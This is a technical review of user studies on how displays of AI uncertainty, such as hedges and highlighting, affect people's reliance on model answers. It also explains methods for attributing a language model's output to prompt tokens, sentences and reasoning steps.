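- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it. The model stated a percentage for each part, and the researchers adjusted these with a published calibration method.
- **Words:** red shading based on token probabilities, darker where the model was less certain. Readers could hover over a word to see its score and move a slider to hide the lower scores.

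| Display | Agreement | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when it was wrong | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Only the word display changed agreement significantly, and it raised it. Readers accepted 5.9 percentage points more of the right answers and 5.6 points more of the wrong ones, so the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out. (A table in the paper gives slightly different figures for right and wrong answers. The ones above come from the paper's text and fit the overall agreement rates.)

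The step display reduced checking. Readers clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. However, they searched more often when the model was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%). In the groups with no display and with word shading, search rates did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Both the step display and the whole-answer display made readers less confident in their own answers, but the whole-answer display had no significant effect on agreement or overall checking.

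Neither accuracy nor speed differed reliably between the groups, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect on accuracy. Each group made 192 judgements of wrong answers. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in how often people accept wrong answers requires about 390 judgements per group, even if every judgement is independent. The positive findings also need repeating, because the study compared three displays with the baseline on ten outcomes per question. Across those thirty comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average at the usual threshold.

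The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The percentages for answers and steps came from the model's own statements, while the shading came from token probabilities, and the bar, diagram and coloured text looked very different. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method and picture, and they reviewed the displays by hand to make sure none suggested far more uncertainty than the others. But the design can't show that word-level detail raises agreement or that step-level detail reduces checking. The diagram, for instance, may have discouraged checking because it set out arguments on both sides, regardless of its percentages. To isolate the effect of detail, researchers would have to compute the scores in one way and draw them in one style, for example by shading either whole steps or single words according to the same token probabilities.

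Readers may have taken the unshaded words as checked, which could explain the higher agreement with word shading. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring passages of text, warns designers about this inference but does not test it on users. The risk is greatest for false claims that a model repeats in every sample, because scores based on agreement between samples leave them unmarked. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

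### Highlighting what needs to be changed

Token probabilities also did poorly as highlights in code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct Python code written by Codex, an early OpenAI code model. Each programmer did three tasks, with up to ten minutes for each. One task had no highlights, one highlighted tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

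To predict the edits, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same code beforehand, with six working on each task. They highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed it. They then set the cut-off for token probability at 0.694 so that both methods highlighted about 200 characters across the three tasks.

| Average per task | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
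|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely-edit highlights than with probability highlights, but the speed advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant. The time limit probably hid part of the difference, because 70% of programmers ran out of time without highlights or with probability highlights, compared with 44% with likely-edit highlights. The differences in tests passed were not significant.

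The likely-edit highlights predicted which tokens programmers would edit and also led them to edit those tokens more often. Programmers edited 46.5% of the tokens this method would have marked when no highlights were shown, and 64.7% when they were. Marking low-probability tokens made almost no difference, with 23.2% edited without highlights and 26.1% with them.

Many of the low-probability tokens were correct, such as function names, comparison operators and the first words of loops, where Codex had several valid ways to continue. In one task the probability highlights missed a keyword that doesn't exist in Python and two values with the wrong capitalisation.

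The result for likely edits is close to a best case, because people had already corrected the exact code that participants saw. A product would need to predict edits to new code, perhaps with a model trained on logs of its own users' corrections. Some programmers may also have relied too much on the highlights. In one task, the only highlight marked a stray "0". Deleting it made the code pass the supplied tests but left an unusual case unhandled. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight made this mistake, compared with five of the 21 others, but these numbers are too small to show a difference. Those three submitted their code sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 and 9.05 minutes for programmers who made the same mistake in the other two conditions.

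Even when the highlights were good, programmers were unsure whether to delete a token, replace it or add something. *U-Lens* (2026), which began with a study of how 12 people read long model answers, divides a reader's response to uncertainty into interpretation, evaluation and decision. The programmers had trouble with the decision. When asked about alternative designs, they wanted an explanation with each highlight. They strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, and they mostly disliked a single score for the whole program because it didn't help them find the error.

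### Uncertainty expressed in words

A short hedge at the start of an answer produced the clearest gain in readers' accuracy. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of all the AI answers were wrong. One group saw the answers unchanged. Two groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). A fourth group saw no AI answers and had to find the information themselves.

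| Group | People | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the model's answers and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not significant. People without AI answers were about as accurate as the first-person group and spent less time per question than people who saw unhedged answers (1.57 versus 2.13 minutes). The model was wrong half the time, so this doesn't show that people would do better without a more accurate one.

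The hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked partly as a general warning. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no hedges at all were right 33.0% of the time. People in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time even when the wrong answer had no hedge, and 52.0% of the time when it had one. These figures come from an exploratory analysis.

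The same analysis gives a rough idea of when a hedge is worth adding. In the first-person group, a hedge raised readers' accuracy on wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and lowered it on right answers by 3.0 points, from 92.2% to 89.2%. First-person hedges therefore improve overall accuracy if more than 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or about 26%, of the hedged answers are wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. In the invented calibration table in the previous section, 50% of answers were wrong in the lowest bin, 35% in the middle bin and 20% in the top bin. A product with those results should use first-person hedges only in the lower two bins. This calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, which will often be false in medicine.

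Hedges also led people to check answers more often. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule about medical advice, and someone who reads a hedge that way has less reason to check the answer. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for unhedged answers.

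Villavicencio and colleagues used a similar set-up and found no gain in accuracy. When no uncertainty was shown, their participants accepted 52% of the wrong answers, compared with 67% in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, so there was less overreliance to correct. The hedge, which comes before the answer, is also harder to ignore than a percentage or a shaded word. Neither explanation is certain, because the two studies used different participants and answers.

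The exact wording of an expression of uncertainty can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those with "I'm pretty confident it's". The last two phrases are close in meaning, and Liu and Cohan's results suggest that a model's choice between such phrases may reveal little about its confidence. A product should therefore use a few fixed phrases tied to a tested score instead of letting the model choose its own.

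Phrases tested in English may not work the same way in other languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) had bilingual speakers do the same kind of trivia task in English and in another language. The study calculated risk by multiplying how often people relied on confident phrases by how often the model was wrong when it used them. The risk was highest in Japanese, at nearly 1.6 times the English figure.

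### Readers' confidence and the model's confidence

Readers of an ordinary answer can hardly tell whether it is right, even when the model's probabilities would help them judge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's confidence. The questions were multiple-choice for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and short-answer trivia for GPT-4o.

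Readers' estimates had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of questions. Readers were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right.

A second experiment varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Readers trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation can therefore weaken the effect of a hedge at the top of a product's answer.

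Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. To do this, they kept only the judgements in which the two already matched, such as those where a low-confidence answer began "I am not sure". In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis, so no reader used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

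When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at judging its answers, but they did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately, even though they could give a different answer from the model's. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader knows or can find a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

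A displayed confidence score can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions and could then revise their answers. In the group that saw a model's answer with its confidence, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, but average confidence in their own answers rose from 68.5% to 84.5%. The gap between confidence and accuracy more than doubled, from 6 to 15 percentage points. The model's answer accounts for some of the rise in confidence, since confidence also rose in the group that saw only the answer.

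### Appropriate reliance, and a positive result for highlighting

When people see the model's answer before giving their own, agreement doesn't show whether the model's answer influenced them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw no AI answers gave the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) addressed this problem by having 400 people answer each question alone, then see a model's advice and answer again. The tasks were logical reasoning problems from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and estimating quantities from images. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or in a form that left the answer implicit.

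These interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. A team that measured only how often people accepted wrong advice would have judged the interventions successful.

Highlighting prompted useful checks in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). A search tool based on a language model gave a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it had used the measurement with the rear seats up. People were unlikely to question the figure without highlighting, but were more likely to send a follow-up query when a colour marked it as uncertain. The colour marked a single number that already looked odd, and people could check it with one question. People rated the search experience 4.2 without highlighting, 3.9 with only uncertain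 figures marked and 3.7 with both certain and uncertain figures marked, but these differences were not significant.

Links to sources can help without an uncertainty score. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people and difficult factual questions. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on correct answers more than sources did.

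### Choosing a display for a given aim

| Aim | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers accepted | A first-person hedge on answers from low-confidence bins | People reject some right answers and may use the product less |
| More checking of particular facts | A highlight on the doubtful figure, with a source or follow-up query one click away | People assume that unmarked text is correct |
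| Faster correction of a draft | Highlights on the words users are most likely to change | Users fix the marked words and stop looking |
| Readers' confidence closer to actual accuracy | A few fixed phrases matched to tested confidence scores, with short explanations | Decisions may not improve |
| Fewer errors when readers can't check | Review by someone who can check | Reviewers need time |

The table omits raw token probabilities because neither experiment that displayed them found a gain in accuracy or speed. In one, they increased agreement with wrong answers as much as with right ones, and in the other, highlighting based on them did no better than no highlighting. After testing them on labelled answers, a practitioner can still use them without displaying them, for instance to choose which answers to hedge or send to a reviewer.

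Few of these aims are compatible with saving time. Likely-edit highlights were the only display that came close to making people faster. People shown impersonal hedges took 2.23 minutes over a hedged answer and 1.84 minutes over an unhedged one. For a team that wants more careful reading, some delay is part of the intended effect.

Before release, a team should test its product with and without the uncertainty display, using answers already known to be right or wrong. The test should record how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, along with final accuracy, time taken and whether people opened a source. The proportion of wrong answers should match what customers see. Participants who see errors in half the answers may become more suspicious than customers who see them in one answer out of twenty, and a warning that helps at the higher error rate can do harm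 at the lower one.

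## Computing which input tokens mattered

Feature importance methods give each prompt token an attribution score to estimate how much it influenced the model's output. Each method explains a quantity F, usually the log-probability of an output token. Some methods change the prompt and run the model again. Others trace F back through the layers of one run, which takes less time but requires access to the model's weights.

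### Erasure

The most direct way to measure a token's contribution is to delete it. Leave-one-out, the simplest erasure method, works as follows.

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the log-probability of the output y.
2. Delete one token, run the model again and record the log-probability of the same output.
3. Subtract the new value from the original one. Restore the token and repeat with the next.

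$$a_i = \ln p(y \mid x) - \ln p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here x is the prompt and x_∖i is the prompt without token i. The invented numbers below show the effects of deleting single words from "The keys to the cabinet". The word "cabinet" matters much more here than in the earlier example about access.

| Deleted word | p("is") | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | |
| cabinet | 0.10 | ln(0.45/0.10) = 1.50 |
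| keys | 0.70 | ln(0.45/0.70) = −0.44 |
| The (first word) | 0.30 | ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.41 |

A positive score means that the word made "is" more probable. Including "cabinet" in the prompt makes "is" 4.5 times as probable. The negative score for "keys" means that this word made "is" less probable, as a plural subject should, but not by enough to make "are" more probable than "is".

Deleting "cabinet" leaves "The keys to the", which needs a noun next, so any verb becomes unlikely and "are" probably becomes less likely too. Some of the 1.50 therefore reflects the need for a verb, singular or plural, after "cabinet", so the score alone doesn't show that the model made the verb agree with the wrong noun. Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" would test the effect of the noun's number alone and keep the sentence grammatical. Scores relative to "are", which a later section explains, deal with the same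 problem.

Deletion also produces text unlike the model's usual input. BERT-style models have a mask token that can replace the removed text, and *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) used it in its tests because BERT was trained with it. Most decoder-only models have no such token, so practitioners delete the text or insert a placeholder, and the choice can change the scores.

### Shapley values and LIME

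Leave-one-out misses evidence that appears more than once in the prompt. Suppose two passages in a customer-service prompt both say that refunds take five working days. The model gives "five" a probability of 0.40 if the prompt contains either passage or both, and 0.05 if it contains neither. Deleting just one passage leaves the probability at 0.40, so each passage scores 0, although together they raise the log-probability by ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08.

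Shapley values, which come from game theory, share out the credit by averaging over every order in which the passages could enter the prompt. The passage that enters first adds 2.08 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each scores 1.04. For d pieces of input, the score of piece i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\bigr]$$

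where N is the set of all pieces, S is a set that leaves out piece i, and F(S) is the log-probability when the prompt contains only the pieces in S. The scores add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one. An exact calculation has to run the model on every subset, which means 1,024 runs for ten pieces. For 1,000 tokens, the number of runs has 302 digits.

In practice, software approximates the average. PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP library, divides the text into spans and gives every token in a span the same score. L-SHAP considers only combinations of a piece with its neighbours.

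LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the original prompt. It deletes random sets of pieces, records F for each shortened prompt, and finds the weights w that best predict the results:

$$w = \arg\min_w \sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi(z^{(j)})\,\bigl(w \cdot z^{(j)} - F(z^{(j)})\bigr)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

In z, a 1 marks a piece that LIME kept and a 0 marks a piece it deleted. The function π weights the samples, usually giving more weight to those closest to the original, and R penalizes complicated solutions. The fitted weights are the attribution scores.

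By default, LIME runs thousands of samples, however short the prompt is. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider this prohibitive for large models. Their variant, C-LIME, uses about five or ten samples per piece of the prompt and deletes only a few pieces at a time, so each sample stays close to the original.

Researchers disagree about the quality of these scores. Modarressi and colleagues left LIME and SHAP out of their comparison because earlier work had found them inefficient and unreliable. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compared six techniques on five BERT-style models and found that LIME did best on several measures, especially agreement with the words people had marked as important. Agreement with people measures plausibility,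 so that result doesn't show whether LIME is faithful.

### Gradient times input

A gradient method replaces the repeated runs with calculus. The model converts token i into a list of numbers, its embedding e_i. One backward pass through the network computes how F would respond to a tiny change in each of these numbers, for all tokens together. Multiplying each response by the number itself and adding up gives one signed score per token:

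$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}$$

Some implementations use the length of the gradient vector instead. The length measures how sensitive the output is to the token, but it is never negative, so "keys" and "cabinet" could get similar scores. Modarressi and colleagues cite a comparison by Bastings and colleagues (2022), in which no way of turning the gradient vector into a single number was consistently best.

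A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while a practitioner usually wants to know what would happen without the word. For example, if a function equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, its gradient at an input of 2 is 0. The input's score is therefore 0, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A similar problem occurs when a language model gives a token a probability near 1. The derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so at p = 0.999 the gradients are close to zero and the scores shrink with them. Explaining the logit instead avoids that particular problem.

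### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a path from a neutral input, the baseline, to the real one. If e′ is the baseline embedding, then

$$a_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(e' + \alpha(e - e')\bigr)}{\partial e_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the function. Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the path, which takes m forward and m backward passes.

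In theory, the scores add up to the difference between F at the real input and F at the baseline. If the two differ noticeably, the calculation needs more points. Modarressi and colleagues used steps of 0.1 and then took the length of each token's vector, which discards the signs and yields values that no longer add up to that difference.

The baseline determines what the scores explain. Common choices are a vector of zeros, the padding token and the end-of-sequence token, and they can give different scores for the same prompt. A token scores 0 if its embedding is the same in the baseline, so a practitioner can exclude parts of the prompt by leaving them unchanged. For example, if the baseline replaces only the retrieved refund policy and keeps the instructions and the customer's question, the scores divide the policy's effect among its words. Replacing the whole prompt would also give scores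 to the question, and these may be much larger than the policy's.

Points in the middle of the path are blends of two embeddings and don't correspond to any real text. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may be weak evidence of how it handles the actual prompt.

### Attention weights

Attention weights look like ready-made attribution scores. At each position i, an attention head computes non-negative weights α_ij that add up to 1 and uses them to combine value vectors v_j, which it computes from position i and the positions before it:

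$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

A common recipe averages the last position's weights over all heads and layers. It takes one forward pass, and tools draw it easily. There are several reasons to doubt the result:

- A large weight on a very small value vector adds little to z_i.
- After the first layer, the vector at the position of "cabinet" already contains information from "keys", so attention to that position is not attention to that word alone.
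- The weights have no sign and do not depend on which output token the practitioner wants to explain. The recipe would give "is" and "are" the same scores.
- The recipe leaves out the feed-forward networks, which transform each position's vector between attention steps, and the final step that produces the logits.

Attention rollout addresses the mixing problem by combining the attention weights of successive layers, so the result refers to the original tokens. Modarressi and colleagues object that rollout reduces each vector's effect to a single number in every layer, losing information each time.

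In tests, attention weights have identified the important parts of the input well for some models and poorly for others. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) added up the attention weights for each sentence of a prompt and checked whether deleting the top-scoring sentences made the response less probable. Attention did nearly as well as the paper's own method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In the comparison by Mersha and colleagues, attention scores changed least when the researchers altered the input slightly, but this stability doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

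Attention may be more useful as an input for estimating importance than as a direct measure of it. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* describes a system for models that reason about images. Raw attention maps are available immediately but don't show what caused an output, so the system learns to predict the effect of removing part of an image from attention features.

Storing the attention weights also takes memory. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads produces about a billion weights for 1,000 tokens, or 2 GB at 16-bit precision. Fast attention code doesn't store them, so a practitioner may have to switch it off to get them.

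### Relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output's logit and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the rules keep the total constant, so the contributions in every layer add up to the logit. For a linear layer, the basic rule is

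$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where x_i is the value of input unit i, w_ij is its weight towards output unit j, and R is relevance. Suppose an output unit has a relevance of 6 and adds up three contributions of 2, 2 and −1. They make up 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 of the total, so the inputs receive 4, 4 and −2. If the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become enormous. Implementations add a small constant to prevent this, at the cost of a slightly inexact total.

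Transformers need extra rules because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Early versions for transformers had rules for attention but didn't pass relevance properly through the feed-forward networks. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, adds rules for attention and normalisation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of it that resembles gradient times input:

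$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x F$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the tilde marks a gradient from a backward pass with modified rules. The method therefore takes about one forward and one backward pass.

The main practical burden is writing rules for every type of layer in the model. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), reduces this work by applying rules to the basic operations that an automatic differentiation library records during the forward pass. A new model then needs new rules only if it contains an operation that has no rule yet.

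### Decomposition: DecompX

DecompX works forwards. It splits the vector at every position into one part for each input token and keeps the parts separate all the way to the output. For position i in layer ℓ, with N input tokens,

$$x_i^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

where the term with i ← k is the part that came from token k. Attention weights multiply the parts and add them by origin. At an activation function, which is not linear, DecompX computes the ratio of output to input and multiplies every part by it. For example, if parts of 3 and −1 add up to 2 and the function turns 2 into 1.9, the ratio is 0.95 and the parts become 2.85 and −0.95. DecompX also divides the model's constant terms among the tokens. At the end, the parts of each class score add up to the score:

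$$y_c = \sum_{k=1}^{N} y_{c \leftarrow k}$$

DecompX gives each class its own set of scores, so it shows which words in a review counted toward "positive" and which toward "negative". On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, masking the words that DecompX ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.627 on average, compared with 0.340 for integrated gradients.

Modarressi and colleagues ran these tests on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and didn't have the resources to evaluate GPT-2 or T5. Memory is one obstacle to applying the method to a large model. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, one layer's parts take up about 8 GB at 16-bit precision. A decoder needs about half that, because each position depends only on itself and earlier tokens.

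*FrugalPrompt* (2025) avoids the obstacle by computing DecompX scores on BERT-type models and using them to shorten prompts for larger models. This may be good enough for shortening prompts, but the scores explain the BERT-type model, not the larger model that answers the prompt.

### From one token to a whole answer

The model makes a separate prediction for each output token, so the five-token answer "Refunds take five working days" has five sets of scores. They form a table with a row for each output token and a column for each prompt token. To explain the whole answer at once, the practitioner keeps its wording fixed and uses the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities as F. The sum can also cover only part of the answer, such as one word.

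A single forward pass over the prompt and the answer gives the log-probability of every answer token. Leave-one-out can therefore measure each input token's effect on every answer token with the same runs it needs for one answer token. Gradient methods can score the input tokens for the answer as a whole in one backward pass, but they need a separate backward pass to score them for each answer token.

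Adding up an input's effects on every output word can hide its effect on the word that matters. Suppose the prompt contains an instruction to skip greetings, which raises the probability of "Refunds" as the first word from 0.04 to 0.98 and so adds 3.20 to the instruction's score. The policy passages gain only 2.08 from their effect on "five", so the instruction ranks above the passages that supplied the fact. A practitioner investigating a wrong number should include only that number in the sum.

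Measuring which input tokens mattered is harder with closed models. If an API returns log-probabilities only for text it has generated, it can't score a fixed answer. After a token is deleted from the input, the model may generate a different answer, and the practitioner then has to compare the new text with the old.

### Sentences and passages

Sentence-level scores are enough for someone who wants to know which policy document caused an answer. Scoring sentences instead of tokens also takes less computation and keeps the shortened prompts readable. For methods whose scores add up to a known total, such as integrated gradients, the practitioner can sum the token scores in each sentence. Leave-one-out requires deleting the whole sentence, because the effect of deleting all its words together may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

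A sentence's total score can be near zero because no word mattered or because strong positive and negative scores cancelled. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* separates these cases by measuring both the overall size of each segment's scores and how consistent their direction is.

**MExGen**, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with large units of text and divides only the important ones. For example, if a prompt has 1,000 tokens in 40 sentences, leave-one-out on the sentences takes 41 runs, including one on the full prompt. Dividing the three highest-scoring sentences into 20 words each adds 60 runs, for a total of 101, compared with 1,001 for deleting every token separately.

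MExGen also works when the model returns only text. It scores how similar the new output is to the original, for instance with BERTScore, which compares the two texts using a BERT model's representations of their words. The resulting scores are only a rough substitute for log-probabilities. For one summarisation model, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.58. The researchers recommend log-probabilities where they are available.

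MExGen can compute the scores with leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP. Leave-one-out is the simplest and did almost as well as the others. One test measured how much the output changes as the top-ranked text is removed, summarized as the area under the curve. With Llama-3-8B on a set of news summaries, the area was 22.1 for leave-one-out, 22.4 for C-LIME and 22.2 for L-SHAP. A model can also be asked to rank the parts of the prompt itself, which takes a single request. With the open model Granite-3.3, the model's own ranking scored 9.5, compared with 18.9 for leave-one-out with log-probabilities. The larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer on another set of news articles, where its own ranking scored 13.5 and MExGen scored 13.5 to 14.1.

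**ContextCite** estimates all the sentence scores together from a small number of random deletions.

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random with equal chance, and record the probability p of the original statement given the remaining text. Repeat, for example, 32 times.
2. Convert each probability to ln(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight-line formula, but the converted values have no such limits.
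3. Find the weights w and the constant b that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} - b - w \cdot v_j\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{s} |w_s|$$

Here v_j records which sentences stayed in run j, and w_s is the score of sentence s. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences from 32 runs. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 scores from 32 results. The LASSO penalty, the last term in the formula, makes this possible by pushing most scores to exactly zero. This suits statements that depend on only a few sentences, which the researchers found to be common. If a statement draws on many sentences, it is better to use more runs, and accuracy improved in some tests with 64 to 256 runs.

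ContextCite finds the text that caused a statement, whether or not that text supports it. If the model turns "up to ten working days" into "ten days guaranteed", ContextCite should still point to the original sentence. An ordinary citation tool looks for supporting text and may find none.

### Long contexts and reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before they answer. Suppose the prompt contains a policy, and the model writes "The policy allows five days" and then answers "five". The answer depends mostly on the reasoning sentence, so a method that keeps the reasoning fixed and scores only the prompt will underestimate the policy's influence.

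CAGE, a method by Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follows the influence back through the earlier output. It runs any attribution method on every generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each sentence's sources add up to 1. Consider these invented shares:

| | Policy | Customer's question | Reasoning sentence |
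|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning sentence | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Direct scores rank the question above the policy. CAGE passes the reasoning sentence's 0.6 back to its own sources, so the policy scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the question 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. If the matrix A holds all the direct shares and I is the identity matrix, the total influence along every path is

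$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, CAGE made the scores of existing methods more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%. However, it can't show that a word worked against the output, so a word like "keys", which did, would disappear.

Running a method on every generated sentence takes more computation as the reasoning gets longer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlashTrace, which treats spans of output as units and traces importance back through the reasoning in a few steps. The paper reports a speed-up of more than 130 times over existing methods.

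*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the model's full response, including its reasoning. It scores the response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by the end-of-sequence token. A backward pass then divides the difference in scores among those tokens. At each operation, it uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs' values instead of the gradient. For the function that levels off at 1, that slope is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives a score of 1. Integrated gradients gave the same result but needed many points along the path. Where an operation multiplies two changing quantities, as attention does, DeltaTrace generally splits their joint effect equally. The signed token scores add up to the measured difference.

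DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total for 16 examples on Qwen3-8B, and FlashTrace took 12.16. DeltaTrace also works on Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some of its attention layers with a recurrent memory that has no ordinary attention weights to display.

Both methods still miss much of the evidence in hard cases. Liang and colleagues, who developed DeltaTrace, tested both by hiding facts in long texts and measuring how much of that evidence each method ranked in the top 10% of tokens. When a question asked for two facts, DeltaTrace recovered 67% of the evidence and FlashTrace 46%. When it asked for eight, they recovered 14% and 8%.

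Another possible refinement is to account for curvature. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) does this by using second derivatives as well as gradients, but the method takes a lot of time and memory. With a 14-billion-parameter model and inputs of 1,024 tokens in batches of eight, the paper reports a runtime of 520 seconds and 47 GB of memory. An approximation reduces these to 375 seconds and 39 GB.

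Token scores for reasoning can be hard to interpret. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that the largest scores fell mostly on whitespace, delimiters and words from the question, and rarely on words such as "Analyze" or "answer". MExGen lets users exclude punctuation and prompt templates from scoring. This makes the explanation tidier but omits any information the model carries at those positions.

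Sentence-level results are easier to interpret. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the models relied heavily on the prompt when they began reasoning, then gradually less. Their reliance began to rise again about 20% to 40% of the way through the output and peaked at about 50% to 80%, perhaps because the models were checking an answer against the question.

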